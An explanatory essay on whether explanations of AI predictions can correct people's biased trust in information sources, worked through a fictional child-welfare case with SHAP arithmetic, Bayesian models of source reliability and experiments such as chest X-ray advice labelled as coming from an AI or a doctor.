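# Can explanations of AI predictions offset people's biases about where evidence comes from?

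## Machine explanations and the sources behind them

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of artificial-intelligence research that tries to make the output of AI systems understandable to people. It produces explanations, which accompany a prediction and show what the prediction is based on. Machine-learning models learn patterns from past records instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. XAI grew because many of these models are too complicated for anyone to read directly, yet hospitals, banks and courts use them. People who read the explanations already trust some sources of information more than others. When that trust doesn't match how reliable a source is, the reader has a source bias, and explaining the prediction might correct the bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

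For example, a caseworker at a county child welfare agency may have to decide whether to send an investigator to a family. Her screen shows a risk score and an explanation listing three items that affected it: a neighbour's report that the children were alone at night, a school record and a police file. She trusts the police file most, because police files have rarely been wrong in her experience, and she assumes the school record is roughly right. She trusts the neighbour's report least, because she has never met the neighbour and has seen many neighbours use the hotline to pursue a quarrel.

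This family is fictional, but real caseworkers do sort their sources this way. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which teams of caseworkers went through 207 reports of suspected maltreatment. The teams believed health workers and police officers, and repeatedly doubted young children and adults in the middle of a divorce. The county's risk score could not reflect any of this because it left out the current report. The transcripts are at best indirect evidence about the effect of explanations, since the screen showed a score from 1 to 20 and the rate at which children with each score went into care, but explained neither. They also don't show whether the doubts were mistaken, as a parent in a custody fight may well have a reason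 to exaggerate.

Such scores can change what happens to families, though not everywhere. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Access to a score led supervisors to place more of the highest-risk children in foster care and to provide more services, with little change for lower-risk cases. Later referrals for maltreatment fell. In Douglas County, Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a team's decision.

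### Predictions, inputs and stakeholders

Here, a prediction is a model's estimate of something that nobody at the agency yet knows. The Douglas County model estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. An input feature, or input, is a fact the model uses to compute that estimate, coded as a number or a category, such as the child's age or the number of earlier referrals. The Douglas County model has 460 inputs. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also face hundreds of data elements on the people in a referral, from demographics to criminal history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes how the county introduced a score to condense these records into something a worker could use. The demand for explanations arises because a single score doesn't show which records produced it.

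An AI system's stakeholders, meaning anyone who uses, oversees or is affected by a decision it assists, might want an explanation. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2022) lists developers, administrators, decision-makers, regulators and the people affected by the decision. In the fictional family's case, the stakeholders are the caseworker and her supervisor, the parents and children, the county, and the team that built the model.

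Suresh, Gomez and colleagues argue in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) that people's roles are a poor guide to what they need to know. A doctor and a patient are both "consumers" of the same medical prediction but bring different knowledge to it. Suresh and colleagues therefore sort people by what they know: formal knowledge from textbooks, instrumental knowledge from working with tools, and personal knowledge, which comes from lived experience and is hard to write down. The caseworker's sense of which neighbours exaggerate is personal knowledge. It is not among the model's inputs, and she can't apply it to the model's score until an explanation names the neighbour.

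### The main kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the prediction. Liao and Varshney describe the two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The weights in that formula serve as the contributions. SHAP uses game theory to divide credit for the prediction among the inputs, as if they were players on a team. It adds the inputs one after another, records how much the prediction changes each time, and averages over every possible order. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed SHAP contributions to child-welfare screeners as red and blue bars, labeled with the screeners' own terms, "risk factors" and "protective factors".

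When the input is a picture, the explanation usually marks the regions that most affected the prediction. One way to find them is to cover part of the image and see how much the prediction changes. If the family's file had contained a photograph of a bruise, the explanation might have been a coloured patch over the bruise.

Another approach is to show similar past cases and their outcomes. Zytek and colleagues also built such a view, with a timeline of referrals, investigations and removals for each earlier family. The screeners objected because their profession discourages deciding one family's case by another's, since this can lead to bias or self-fulfilling prophecies. The team kept the view out of the decision tool. Similar cases also make the problem of sources larger, because each earlier case relied on its own neighbours' reports and police files.

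Some methods learn to write reasons for a prediction from explanations that people wrote for the same kind of decision. These reasons can help a layperson judge whether the prediction is plausible, but Liao and Varshney class them as a complete approximation because they translate the model's reasoning into human terms and do not record its computation. LIME has a milder version of this problem because its linear formula only approximates the model.

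Finally, a system can cite documents. *Questioning the AI* (2020), an interview study with 20 designers at IBM, describes a clinical tool that searches for medical papers matching the patient and displays their evidence for or against a treatment. The tool's designer wanted to copy what a doctor would do if asked for evidence.

These formats differ considerably in how much they show the reader about the source. A citation shows the doctor the journal's name, while a coloured patch on a photograph doesn't show who took it. Feature attribution falls somewhere in between, and how much it shows depends largely on how the feature is labelled. "Two earlier incidents" and "police file: two earlier incidents" can describe the same input with the same contribution, but only the second prompts the caseworker to think about the police.

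### A worked example

Suppose that the average family referred to the agency scores 0.20, a 20 per cent chance that the authorities will remove a child within two years. This average is the baseline. For the family on the caseworker's screen, feature attribution adds three contributions to it:

| Item | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Baseline (average referred family) | 0.20 |
| Police file: two earlier call-outs | +0.18 |
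| Neighbour's report: children alone at night | +0.09 |
| School record: regular attendance | −0.05 |
| Score | 0.42 |

The police file did the most to raise the score, and the school record lowered it a little. To see what a figure like 0.09 consists of, take the simplest possible model, a weighted sum of its inputs. If the inputs vary independently of one another, SHAP then gives each of them the contribution

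contribution = weight × (value for this family − average value)

Suppose the neighbour input is 1 if there is a report of children left alone and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that its weight is 0.10 and that one referred family in ten has such a report. For a family with a report, the input's contribution is 0.10 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09.

This calculation does not include the neighbour's honesty or eyesight. The input is 1 and the contribution is 0.09 whether the neighbour watched the children through the window for three evenings or made the story up after a row about parking. The contribution measures how much the model used the report, and the caseworker needs other information to judge whether the report deserved to count that much.

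She can at least work out how much the report affects the score. Without it, the input would be 0, its contribution would be 0.10 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.01, and the score would drop to 0.32. Being able to find the disputed evidence and calculate the score without it helps her if she is right about the neighbour, but if she is wrong, it helps her discard sound evidence.

The weight does reflect reliability slightly, but only the reliability of neighbours in general. If most neighbours' reports in the past records were false, families with such a report would have looked much like families without one, and the model would have learned a small weight. But the weight also depends on how serious the reported problem is. If false reports carry no information, a weight of 0.10 could come from reports that are always true, about something that raises the risk by 0.10, or from reports that are true half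 the time, about something that raises it by 0.20. The caseworker cannot tell these apart from the contribution, and she learns nothing about this particular neighbour either way.

### Five meanings of "source"

The neighbour is a source in one sense of the word. Studies of trust in AI use "source" in at least five senses, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

1. Who gives the advice. A score of 0.42 could come from a model or from a colleague with twenty years in the job. Experimenters can attach either name to identical advice, and the name is then a source label.
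2. Where the case data came from. These are the neighbour, the school and the police. People can be wrong about this without noticing. Caseworkers in Douglas County expected high scores for families whose parents had criminal records, and Eiermann and colleagues point out that the model had no criminal-justice data. The caseworkers had seen the court records themselves, separately, and assumed that the model had too.
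3. Where the training data came from, meaning the past records from which the model learned its weights. The Douglas County model learned from the Denver metropolitan area with Douglas County left out. A caseworker could trust every document in a family's file and still wonder whether patterns from Denver hold where she works.
4. What type of study or document an explanation cites. A doctor may rate a randomized trial above an analysis of patient records, and a reader may rate one newspaper above another.
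5. Who wrote the explanation. It might be a standard piece of software, a language model, the company that sells the system or the agency that uses it. Earlier research that Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) review in *Information That Matters* suggests that people who distrust an institution also distrust its systems and the explanations that come with them.

One person can have a different attitude to each of these. The caseworker might think well of the model and badly of the neighbour, and have no view about Denver. An experiment that swaps "AI" for "human expert" on a piece of advice tests the first meaning and provides little evidence of how she would treat a police file.

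### Whether users ask where information comes from

People say they want to know an AI system's sources when interviewers raise the subject. In *Expectation management in AI*, Kinney, Anastasiadou and colleagues (2024) interviewed five physicians about a hypothetical diagnosis and treatment aid, and five teachers and four students about a hypothetical system like ChatGPT. Wanting to know the system's sources was the first theme to emerge in all three groups. One teacher compared the system to pupils who cite Wikipedia, and asked, "well where did Wikipedia get it?" Physicians wanted the most detail. Several asked for the type, size and duration of the trials behind a recommendation, and for funding sources and conflicts of interest, partly because they suspected that commercial interests would shape the system's recommendations.

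Most interviewees also expected to go back to the sources when they disagreed with an answer. The physicians were less sure this would happen in practice, and predicted that tired colleagues would follow the system without checking. Kinney and colleagues thought that chatbots such as ChatGPT were incompatible with the wish for exact sources. That view is out of date because chatbots can now search the web and link to documents.

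The study included only fourteen interviews, and the interviewers asked directly whether it mattered where the answers came from. Almost everyone says yes to that question. The evidence is also indirect, because it records what people say they want. No one in the study judged the same case with and without information about its source.

The designers in *Questioning the AI* reported that users of their products asked similar questions, including "where did the data come from", meaning the training data. They said such questions came up mostly in the first days with a new system, while in daily use people cared most about why the system had made a particular prediction. The designers also said some users hoped that explanations would reduce their own biases, and one designer thought these users would need to see the evidence on both sides. These accounts are second-hand, since the study did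 not interview the users.

Schmude and colleagues came closer to finding out what people ask when nobody prompts them. They gave 24 people in Austria, including job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers, a description of either an algorithm that predicts a job-seeker's chances of employment or a wristband that detects falls. Participants could question the researcher for half an hour before they had to vote on whether to adopt the system. They had no prompts for the first fifteen minutes. For the second fifteen, they had a printed list of questions, including one about the source of the training data.

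The researchers counted 388 questions, of which 43 were about data, and people asked most of those only after the list appeared. In the employment case, however, people asked about inputs without any prompt. They wanted to know which facts about a job-seeker the system used, how much each one counted and why it was included.

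## When distrust of a source is a bias, and what offsetting it means

The caseworker in the fictional family's case can see that the neighbour's report added 0.09 to the score, but she still has to decide how much to believe the neighbour. Her doubts are a source bias only if they don't match how reliable the neighbour is. To judge that, someone has to work out how much a report from a partly reliable person should change her belief. Philosophers and psychologists often take the standard from Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, stress the importance of such optimal models for measuring bias. A researcher who doesn't know how much a report should have changed people's beliefs can't tell whether it changed them too little.

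### A source that may or may not be reliable

In *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) asked how much a scientist can learn from an instrument that may not work. Their answer applies equally to witnesses. In their highly simplified model, a source is either fully reliable and reports the truth, or fully unreliable and reports at random. The listener doesn't know which, and assigns probability r to the source being reliable. An unreliable source says "yes" with probability a, whatever the facts.

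Suppose the neighbour tells the hotline that the children were alone at night. If they really were alone, this "yes" could have come from a reliable neighbour (probability r) or from an unreliable one who happened to say it (probability (1 − r)a). If they weren't alone, only an unreliable neighbour could have said it. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the report favours the claim, is the probability of a "yes" if the claim is true divided by the probability of a "yes" if it is false:

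likelihood ratio = [r + (1 − r)a] / [(1 − r)a]

Under Bayes' rule, the caseworker multiplies the odds she gave the claim before the call by this ratio. Suppose she thought there was a 0.3 chance that the children had been alone, which makes the odds 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Suppose too that an unreliable neighbour is no better than a coin toss, so a is 0.5. If she trusts the neighbour at r = 0.8, the ratio is (0.8 + 0.1)/0.1 = 9, the odds rise to 3.86, and her belief rises to 0.79. If she trusts the neighbour only at r = 0.4, the ratio is (0.4 + 0.3)/0.3 = 2.33, the odds rise to 1, and her belief rises only to 0.50.

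The 29 points between those two figures come from trust alone. A rational caseworker who rates a police officer's reliability at 0.8 and the neighbour's at 0.4 will show a source gap of this size. Whether the gap is a bias depends on how often neighbours like this one are reliable. If the true figure is 0.8, her estimate is 29 points too low, but if it's 0.4, she has made no mistake.

Less obviously, a matters about as much as r. If a neighbour rings the hotline about everything and would say "yes" nine times out of ten without having seen anything, then with r still at 0.4, the ratio drops to 1.74 and the caseworker's belief rises only to 0.43. If the neighbour has never called anyone about anything and would make up such a report only one time in ten, the ratio is 7.67 and the caseworker's belief reaches 0.77, nearly as high as with the neighbour she trusted twice as much. So "I don't trust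 him" can mean that he probably doesn't know, or that he would have said it anyway. An essay published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science describes models in which unreliable sources are biased rather than random. In Claveau's version, a source biased towards "yes" always says yes, which amounts to setting a to 1.

A person's reliability can also be split into expertise (being able to give accurate information) and trustworthiness (intending to give it), as in a model by Harris and colleagues that Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018) build on in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*. A carpenter may know wood well and still recommend the wrong kind because she has a surplus to sell. The neighbour may be honest but have bad eyesight. Hahn, Harris and Corner point out in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional theories of argument did not address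 how a source's reliability affects the strength of an argument.

### Trust changes as well

The call is evidence about the neighbour as well as the children. With r = 0.4, the overall chance of hearing "yes" was 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The chance that the neighbour was reliable and said "yes" was 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, because a reliable neighbour says yes only if the children were alone. So although the call makes the caseworker more confident that the children were alone, it lowers the probability that the neighbour is reliable from 0.4 to 0.12/0.42, or about 0.29.

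This seeming contradiction follows from how often each sort of neighbour would say "yes". A reliable one would say it 30 per cent of the time and a coin-tosser 50 per cent, so a "yes" is slightly more typical of coin-tossers. In general, trust in a source falls when the prior probability of its claim was below a, and rises when it was above a.

Two reasonable people can therefore hear the same reports and end up disagreeing more. Henderson and Gebharter show this with a Bayesian model in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*. Psychologists often explain polarisation by saying that people process evidence to suit what they already believe, but the model excludes that influence. The people in it start with different views about how reliable the sources are, and their beliefs can still polarise. So if two caseworkers disagree more after reading a file than before, that alone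 doesn't show that either of them is biased.

Real people revise their trust in roughly this way. Madsen and colleagues told 100 people that the historical rate of British stock market crashes was 5 per cent, then asked how likely a crash was within six months. The average answer was 0.29. Participants then read reports from three economists, one after another, each of whom was certain that a crash was coming. Participants' trust started at 0.64, fell after the first report, and recovered to 0.62 by the third as the other economists agreed. They also regained trust in the first economist, who had said nothing new. By then, their belief in a crash had risen to 0.65.

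Madsen and colleagues then told the same people that all three economists had gone to the same school and used the same models. If the school had a reputation for sloppy teaching, belief in the crash fell back to 0.32 and trust to 0.34. If the school was excellent, belief still fell, to 0.55. This was sensible, since agreement among three people who learned the same method is weaker evidence than agreement among three who didn't. In a parallel story about Norwegian salmon, where the experts predicted something likely, their agreement barely changed trust. The results match the model only in direction, because the researchers used just two stories.

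*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) found that people can take a distrusted person's word as evidence for the opposite. In the study, 99 volunteers, mostly from Lund University mailing lists, rated how convincing some claims were from 0 to 10, then rated them again after learning who had made them. One claim was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. A good source, such as a clinical nurse specialist, raised ratings by 1.84 points on average, and a bad one, such as "Michael, who is a drug addict", lowered them by 0.72. A repeat with 79 online workers gave a rise of 2.23 and a fall of 1.73. Bovens and Hartmann's model can't produce these falls, because its likelihood ratio is 1 at r = 0, so a source can at worst leave the listener's belief unchanged.

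Other participants rated the speakers instead of the claims. An expected claim raised the speaker's rating by about half a point in both samples. An unexpected claim lowered it by 1.12 points among the Lund volunteers but by only 0.2 among the online workers, a change too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### Which facts could change r

A fact about the neighbour should change r only if it would be more likely with a reliable neighbour than with an unreliable one, or the other way round. A track record passes this test. Bovens and Hartmann give the example of archaeologists who want to know whether a dating technique works, and try it on objects that have their dates chiselled into them. The caseworker could do the same by looking up earlier calls from the neighbour that investigators were able to check. A coin-tosser gets each one right half the time. Starting from 0.4, one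 confirmed call brings r to 0.57, two bring it to 0.73 and three to 0.84, at which point a new "yes" carries her from 0.3 to 0.83. (A single wrong call would take r to zero, which is absurdly strict for human beings and comes from defining "reliable" as never wrong.)

Without such a record, she can only judge the neighbour by whether the report fits what she already believes. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) compare estimating the quality of evidence from outcomes with estimating it from expectations. They find that simulated people who misjudge that quality can still end up with less accurate beliefs, even if they reason perfectly in every other respect.

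An independent check also passes the test. If a second neighbour, whom she also trusts at 0.4 and who hasn't spoken to the first, says the same thing, her belief rises from 0.50 to 0.70, and her trust in the first neighbour returns from 0.29 to 0.40. If the first neighbour calls again instead, her belief rises only to 0.61 if an unreliable caller would toss the coin again, and it shouldn't rise at all if an unreliable caller would repeat the same lie.

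Bovens and Hartmann show that independence isn't always better. When r and a are both low, a second "yes" from the same source can be worth more than one from a new source, because it is strong evidence that the first wasn't chance. With some sources, additional reports lower belief. Suppose the caseworker has little trust in a neighbour who says yes to nearly everything, and the neighbour reports one weak sign of neglect and then a different one. The second report can leave the caseworker less sure of the neglect than she was after the first, since it mostly confirms that this neighbour says yes to everything.

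The contribution of 0.09 doesn't pass the test because it is the same whether the neighbour is honest or lying, so r should not change. A caseworker who distrusts the neighbour more or less after reading "+0.09" has made a mistake.

The rest of the explanation might still help her, because it puts other evidence beside the neighbour's. The police file lists two earlier call-outs, which look like corroboration, but the same neighbour may have called the police. If so, the file rests partly on the neighbour's word, and she would be counting one witness twice. Feature attribution shows the two items on separate lines with separate contributions, and doesn't show that they have a common origin.

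### Doubts of other kinds

People sometimes refuse to change their beliefs for reasons other than the source. Bovens and Hartmann's full model adds a step because scientists usually test a consequence of a hypothesis rather than the hypothesis itself. Suppose the caseworker wants to know whether the children are in danger, and believes that parents leave children alone at night in 75 per cent of dangerous homes and 25 per cent of safe ones. She trusts the neighbour at 0.8. The likelihood ratio is now (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.1)/(0.25 × 0.8 + 0.1) = 2.33, and her belief in danger rises from 0.3 to 0.50.

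That is the figure she reached earlier by trusting the neighbour at 0.4 and treating a night alone as the whole question. Two caseworkers could therefore hold the same final belief, one because she doubts the neighbour and the other because she doubts that a night alone matters. To help tell them apart, a researcher could ask each to suppose that the report is certainly true. The belief of the one who doubts the neighbour would then be 1, and the other's would be 0.56. Explaining why the neighbour can be trusted would be of little use to the caseworker who doubts the relevance of a night alone.

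The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for giving a speaker too little credibility because of a prejudice about the speaker's identity. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) summarises the idea and applies it to what AI systems say about their inner states. Testimonial injustice overlaps with source bias but isn't the same. Fricker distinguishes informants, people who convey information, from mere sources of information, such as a thermometer. In her terms, the neighbour is an informant and the school's attendance sheet is a mere source. Source bias, as used here, can apply to either, so a caseworker who wrongly distrusts the attendance sheet shows source bias but doesn't commit testimonial injustice.

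She can also commit the injustice without the bias. She might give a father 0.4 because of his accent, when he happens to make things up and 0.4 is about right. Her trust would then match his reliability by luck. By Petruzella's account of the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, she has still wronged the father, even if the low rating did him no harm, because she owed him an assessment on relevant grounds. Researchers can't detect this wrong with an experiment that measures only how accurate people's trust is.

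### Hard cases

The caseworker has seen many neighbours use the hotline to pursue a quarrel, which is a reasonable ground for a low r. But her experience is probably a bad sample, because quarrels are memorable and reports that the agency screened out were never confirmed or refuted. If staff screen out neighbours' reports because they distrust neighbours, the files will contain few confirmed reports from neighbours, and the next caseworker will cite those files as grounds for distrust. Petruzella borrows from Goldberg the doctrine of contaminated evidence, which holds that people should not rely on evidence whose standing depends on the prejudice in question. Under this doctrine, she should discard the files as support for 0.4. She can only learn what number to use instead by investigating some reports she would normally screen out.

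A belief about a person can raise a moral objection even when it rests on a sound statistic. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, use "profiling" to mean forming a belief about a person from a generalisation about a group that includes them. They discuss apparent dilemmas in which the evidence supports such a belief but holding it would be unethical. They disagree with each other about whether a profiling belief wrongs someone if nobody acts on it or finds out. Defining source bias as a mismatch between trust and reliability doesn't resolve these questions, so a caseworker could be free of source bias and still be morally at fault.

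Some people have good reason to distrust a system because it has harmed people like them. Ma and Valton mention racial profiling by American police, which has led to injustices particularly against Black and Indigenous communities, and COMPAS, a program that scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. COMPAS gave a score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman whose record consisted of four juvenile misdemeanours, and a 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man whose record included two armed robberies and an attempted one. A Black defendant who has read about these cases has a reason beyond prejudice to doubt her own score, although two cases can't establish an error rate.

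Suppose the fictional mother is Black and trusts the police file at 0.4, while the caseworker trusts it at 0.8. Both may be right, because a file can be accurate for most families and much less accurate for families whom officers stop and report more readily. The value of r always depends on which source is being judged and what it is reporting on. If 0.4 is correct for the mother's own case, an explanation that raised her trust to 0.8 would create a source bias.

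She would also be right to scrutinize the explanation. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, review work showing that people can deliberately manipulate SHAP and LIME to present a discriminatory model as fair, and other work in which explanations were systematically worse for demographic minorities. If she doubts the county, its explanation is one more report from a source she doubts. Her position fits a result from Bovens and Hartmann. Adding a theory that supports an instrument's reliability always strengthens the evidence from a positive report, provided the theory is independent of the hypothesis under test. If the two are not independent, adding the theory can leave a listener less convinced. An audit of files on families like hers, by somebody with no stake in the result, ought to sway the mother instead.

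Suppose the county did reform its policing, and such an audit exists and came out well, but nobody ever showed it to her. Her 0.4 is then too low, so she has a source bias by the definition used here, even though she is being entirely reasonable given what she knows. The definition compares trust with the facts, whereas rationality depends on the evidence a person has. A source bias is therefore not always a defect in someone's thinking, and the remedy for this mother is the missing information.

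### Measuring an offset

To find out whether explanations correct a source bias, an experimenter needs four groups of people: some see a trusted source and others a distrusted one, with an explanation or without. The experimenter measures uptake in each group, for example as the percentage who follow the advice. The offset is then a difference of differences:

offset = (trusted − distrusted, without explanation) − (trusted − distrusted, with explanation)

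Say that without an explanation 70 per cent follow the trusted source and 50 per cent the distrusted one. Here are some things that an explanation might do:

| Explanation | Trusted source | Distrusted source | Gap | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 50 | 20 | |
| A | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 75 | 70 | 5 | 15 |
| C | 55 | 50 | 5 | 15 |
| D | 60 | 75 | −15 | 35 |

Explanation A is the most likely to mislead. With it, ten more people in every hundred followed the distrusted source, but people also followed the trusted source more, so the bias did not change. Researchers who had no trusted source for comparison would wrongly conclude that the explanation overcame distrust. B is what people have in mind when they hope that explanations will help. C has the same offset as B, but only because people trust the trusted source less; they trust the distrusted source no more than before.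 D has the largest offset, and it reverses the bias, so people now favor the source they used to distrust.

So an offset means little without the four figures behind it, and it's desirable only if the two sources are equally reliable. If the police file deserves 0.8 and the neighbour 0.4, the 29-point gap in the caseworker's belief is correct, and an explanation that closed it would make her decisions worse. Experimenters can make sources equal by attaching different labels to identical advice, as in the X-ray experiments of the next section, but the participants don't know that the sources are equal. Outside the laboratory a label may well carry information, so trusting one label more could be a sensible guess that happens to be wrong in the experiment. Showing participants each source's track record would remove that justification for the gap.

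Offsets are also hard to detect. With 100 people in each of the four groups, explanation B's 15-point offset has a standard error of about 9 points, so the result would be compatible with no offset. An experimenter would need roughly 300 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A small study that finds no offset therefore doesn't rule out that explanations help.

The results also depend on what the experimenter measures. Collins and colleagues and Madsen and colleagues both collected ratings, which may not predict what people do. A caseworker who rates a neighbour's report at 6 out of 10 instead of 4 may still not send an investigator. People can also say that they want to check sources and then not do it when they are busy, as physicians interviewed by Kinney and colleagues predicted of tired coworkers. Trust ratings also can't replace belief ratings, because trust and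 belief can move in opposite directions. In the worked example, the neighbour's call raised belief from 0.3 to 0.50 but lowered trust from 0.4 to 0.29, and Madsen and colleagues' participants showed the same pattern after the first economist. An experimenter who measured only trust would have wrongly concluded that the report backfired.

Whether an explanation offsets the bias can even depend on the scale used to measure the gap. Explanation A left the gap at 20 percentage points. As a ratio, the gap narrowed from 1.40 (70/50) to 1.33 (80/60). As a ratio of odds, which many statistical programs use for yes-or-no decisions, it widened from 2.33 to 2.67. All three measures are legitimate. Explanation B is more convincing because it narrows the gap on all of them. An experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the data, and be suspicious of any offset that disappears on another scale.

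The gap can also shrink because people are already nearly certain. If other evidence had brought the caseworker to 0.9 before the neighbour called, then a neighbour trusted at 0.8 would take her to 0.99 and one trusted at 0.4 to 0.95. The gap has shrunk from 29 points to about 3, though she trusts the neighbour no more than she did. An explanation that listed enough other evidence against the family could therefore produce what looks like a large offset, because the neighbour's report would matter less. If people take a distrusted source's word as evidence for the opposite, as in Collins and colleagues' experiments, an explanation could also narrow the gap by getting them to ignore the source altogether.

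### When prior beliefs do the work of the explanation

In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) tested how much people's prior beliefs can distort a comparison of explanation methods. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. Unlike source bias, it concerns content. It is also distinct from confirmation bias, which comes up later in connection with the information a model relies on. The experiments did not vary the source of the evidence, so they bear on source bias indirectly, but the problem they found would affect a study of sources in the same way.

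A common test of an explanation asks people to predict what the model will answer. If they can, the explanation has presumably shown them how the model works. But a good model is mostly right, so people can do well by ignoring the explanation and answering the question themselves. González and colleagues therefore used two models that answer questions about short Wikipedia passages. One was accurate. They had trained the other to follow a poor rule, which was to pick the first place in the passage where the last word of the question occurs. They also ran both models on passages with an added sentence that misleads software but not people.

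They compared two ways of highlighting the ten words that mattered most. The gradient method measures how much the model's output would change with a tiny change to each word. Integrated gradients adds up such measurements along a path from a neutral reference input to the actual passage, which avoids some known faults of the simpler method. The 123 participants saw the model's real answer after every question, so that they could learn. These are the shares of the model's answers that they predicted correctly:

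| Test | No explanation | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, ordinary passages | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Accurate model, misleading sentence | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Silly rule, ordinary passages | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Silly rule, misleading sentence | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Integrated gradients do better than plain gradients on the usual test, which uses an accurate model and ordinary passages. With the silly rule, where knowing the right answer doesn't help, plain gradients do better by about ten points. People who had no explanation never worked out the rule. On ordinary passages, they kept choosing the correct answer about half the time, even though they repeatedly saw that the model had chosen something else.

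In a further experiment, 48 people looked at the highlighted words from two models and picked the better model. When they chose between the accurate model and the one with the silly rule, they scored 0.95 with integrated gradients and 0.89 with plain gradients, a difference that could be due to chance. González and colleagues then replaced the silly model with a mediocre one, whose mistakes were less glaring. People still scored 0.85 with plain gradients. With integrated gradients they scored 0.52, about what they'd have scored by guessing, and in half of their comments they complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant.

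These results don't prove that plain gradients are the better method. The participants were online workers, and González and colleagues think that engineers might get more out of integrated gradients. The methods also differed in how much practice people needed, and the figures in the table exclude each person's first 15 questions. But the method that came out ahead on the standard test fell behind when people couldn't rely on what they already believed.

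A study of source bias can fail in the same way. If the trusted source is right in every case participants see, they can score perfectly by following their prejudice, and any explanation they are shown will look effective. The experimenter has to include some families where the neighbour saw what happened and the police file belongs to someone else with the same surname.

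## Explained advice labelled as coming from an AI or a person

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, attributed the same advice about chest X-rays to either an AI or a person. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in doing so. Each participant saw eight patients, each with a short history, an X-ray, and advice consisting of findings and a diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all of the advice. Some participants read that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and the others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. The study described both advisers as performing on par with experts in the field. The advice was wrong for two of the eight patients.

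The physicians rated each piece of advice from 1 to 7 on how much they agreed with it, how useful it was, how much they trusted its source and whether they would consult that source again, and Gaube and colleagues averaged the four ratings. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from the AI (0.53, standard error 0.15). The advice and the stated track record were the same either way, so this looks like a source bias against the AI. Among the other physicians, the gap was 0.22 points (p = 0.165). If the label made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in six.

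The label had no detectable effect on the diagnoses. Radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than from Dr. Johnson, but they followed it about as often. Wrong advice had a very large effect under either label. Radiologists' accuracy was 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice, and the other physicians' was 38 points lower. About 28 per cent of the radiologists and 42 per cent of the other physicians followed the wrong advice both times.

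*Vis Ex Machina* (Zehrung, Singhal and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar split from an exploratory study of software that recommends charts. Participants generally said they preferred recommendations from people. But when they compared actual recommendations, they judged them by whether the charts included the data they considered relevant, and the source made little difference. Neither experiment varied the explanation, so they show the effect of labelling the source but not whether explanations can offset it.

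### The same X-rays with arrows

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reused the patients and explained some of the advice with arrows pointing at the part of the X-ray that determined the diagnosis. Each physician saw arrows for four patients, picked at random, and none for the other four, with the same adviser's name throughout. Dr. Johnson's advice came with arrows as often as the AI's did, so the experiment has all four conditions needed to measure an offset.

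The analysis covers 222 physicians and six of the original eight patients. It excludes one patient whose X-ray was normal, so there was no abnormality for an arrow to mark, and another whose arrows were missing because of a technical fault. All the advice was correct this time, so the researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate whenever the physician agreed with the advice, with or without a slight modification. Accuracy and uptake are therefore the same measure here.

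Without arrows, the odds that a physician agreed with the advice were 2.10 times as high when it was labelled as the AI's as when it was labelled as Dr. Johnson's (95 per cent interval 1.22 to 3.59). Arrows multiplied the odds of agreeing with Dr. Johnson by 2.30 (1.37 to 3.85). The interaction, the factor by which arrows changed the label's odds ratio, measures the offset. It was 0.57, so the odds ratio fell from 2.10 without arrows to about 1.20 with them (2.10 × 0.57).

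Converted into percentages for a typical physician who isn't a radiologist, the regression gives roughly these rates of agreement:

| | Dr. Johnson | AI | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 85 | 92 | 7 | 2.10 |
| Arrows | 93 | 94 | 1 | 1.20 |

This is the pattern people hope explanations will produce. Participants agreed more with both advisers, and they agreed with the less trusted one almost as often as with the other. The gap narrowed whether measured in percentage points, as a ratio or as an odds ratio.

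But the interaction has a p-value of 0.139 and a 95 per cent interval of 0.27 to 1.20, which includes 1, the value that would mean no offset. If the label's odds ratio without arrows was 2.10, the odds ratio with arrows could be anywhere from 0.57, a clear preference for Dr. Johnson, to 2.52, a wider gap than before. If the true interaction is 0.57, an experiment would need something like 800 physicians to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Gaube and colleagues aimed for 256 and recruited fewer.

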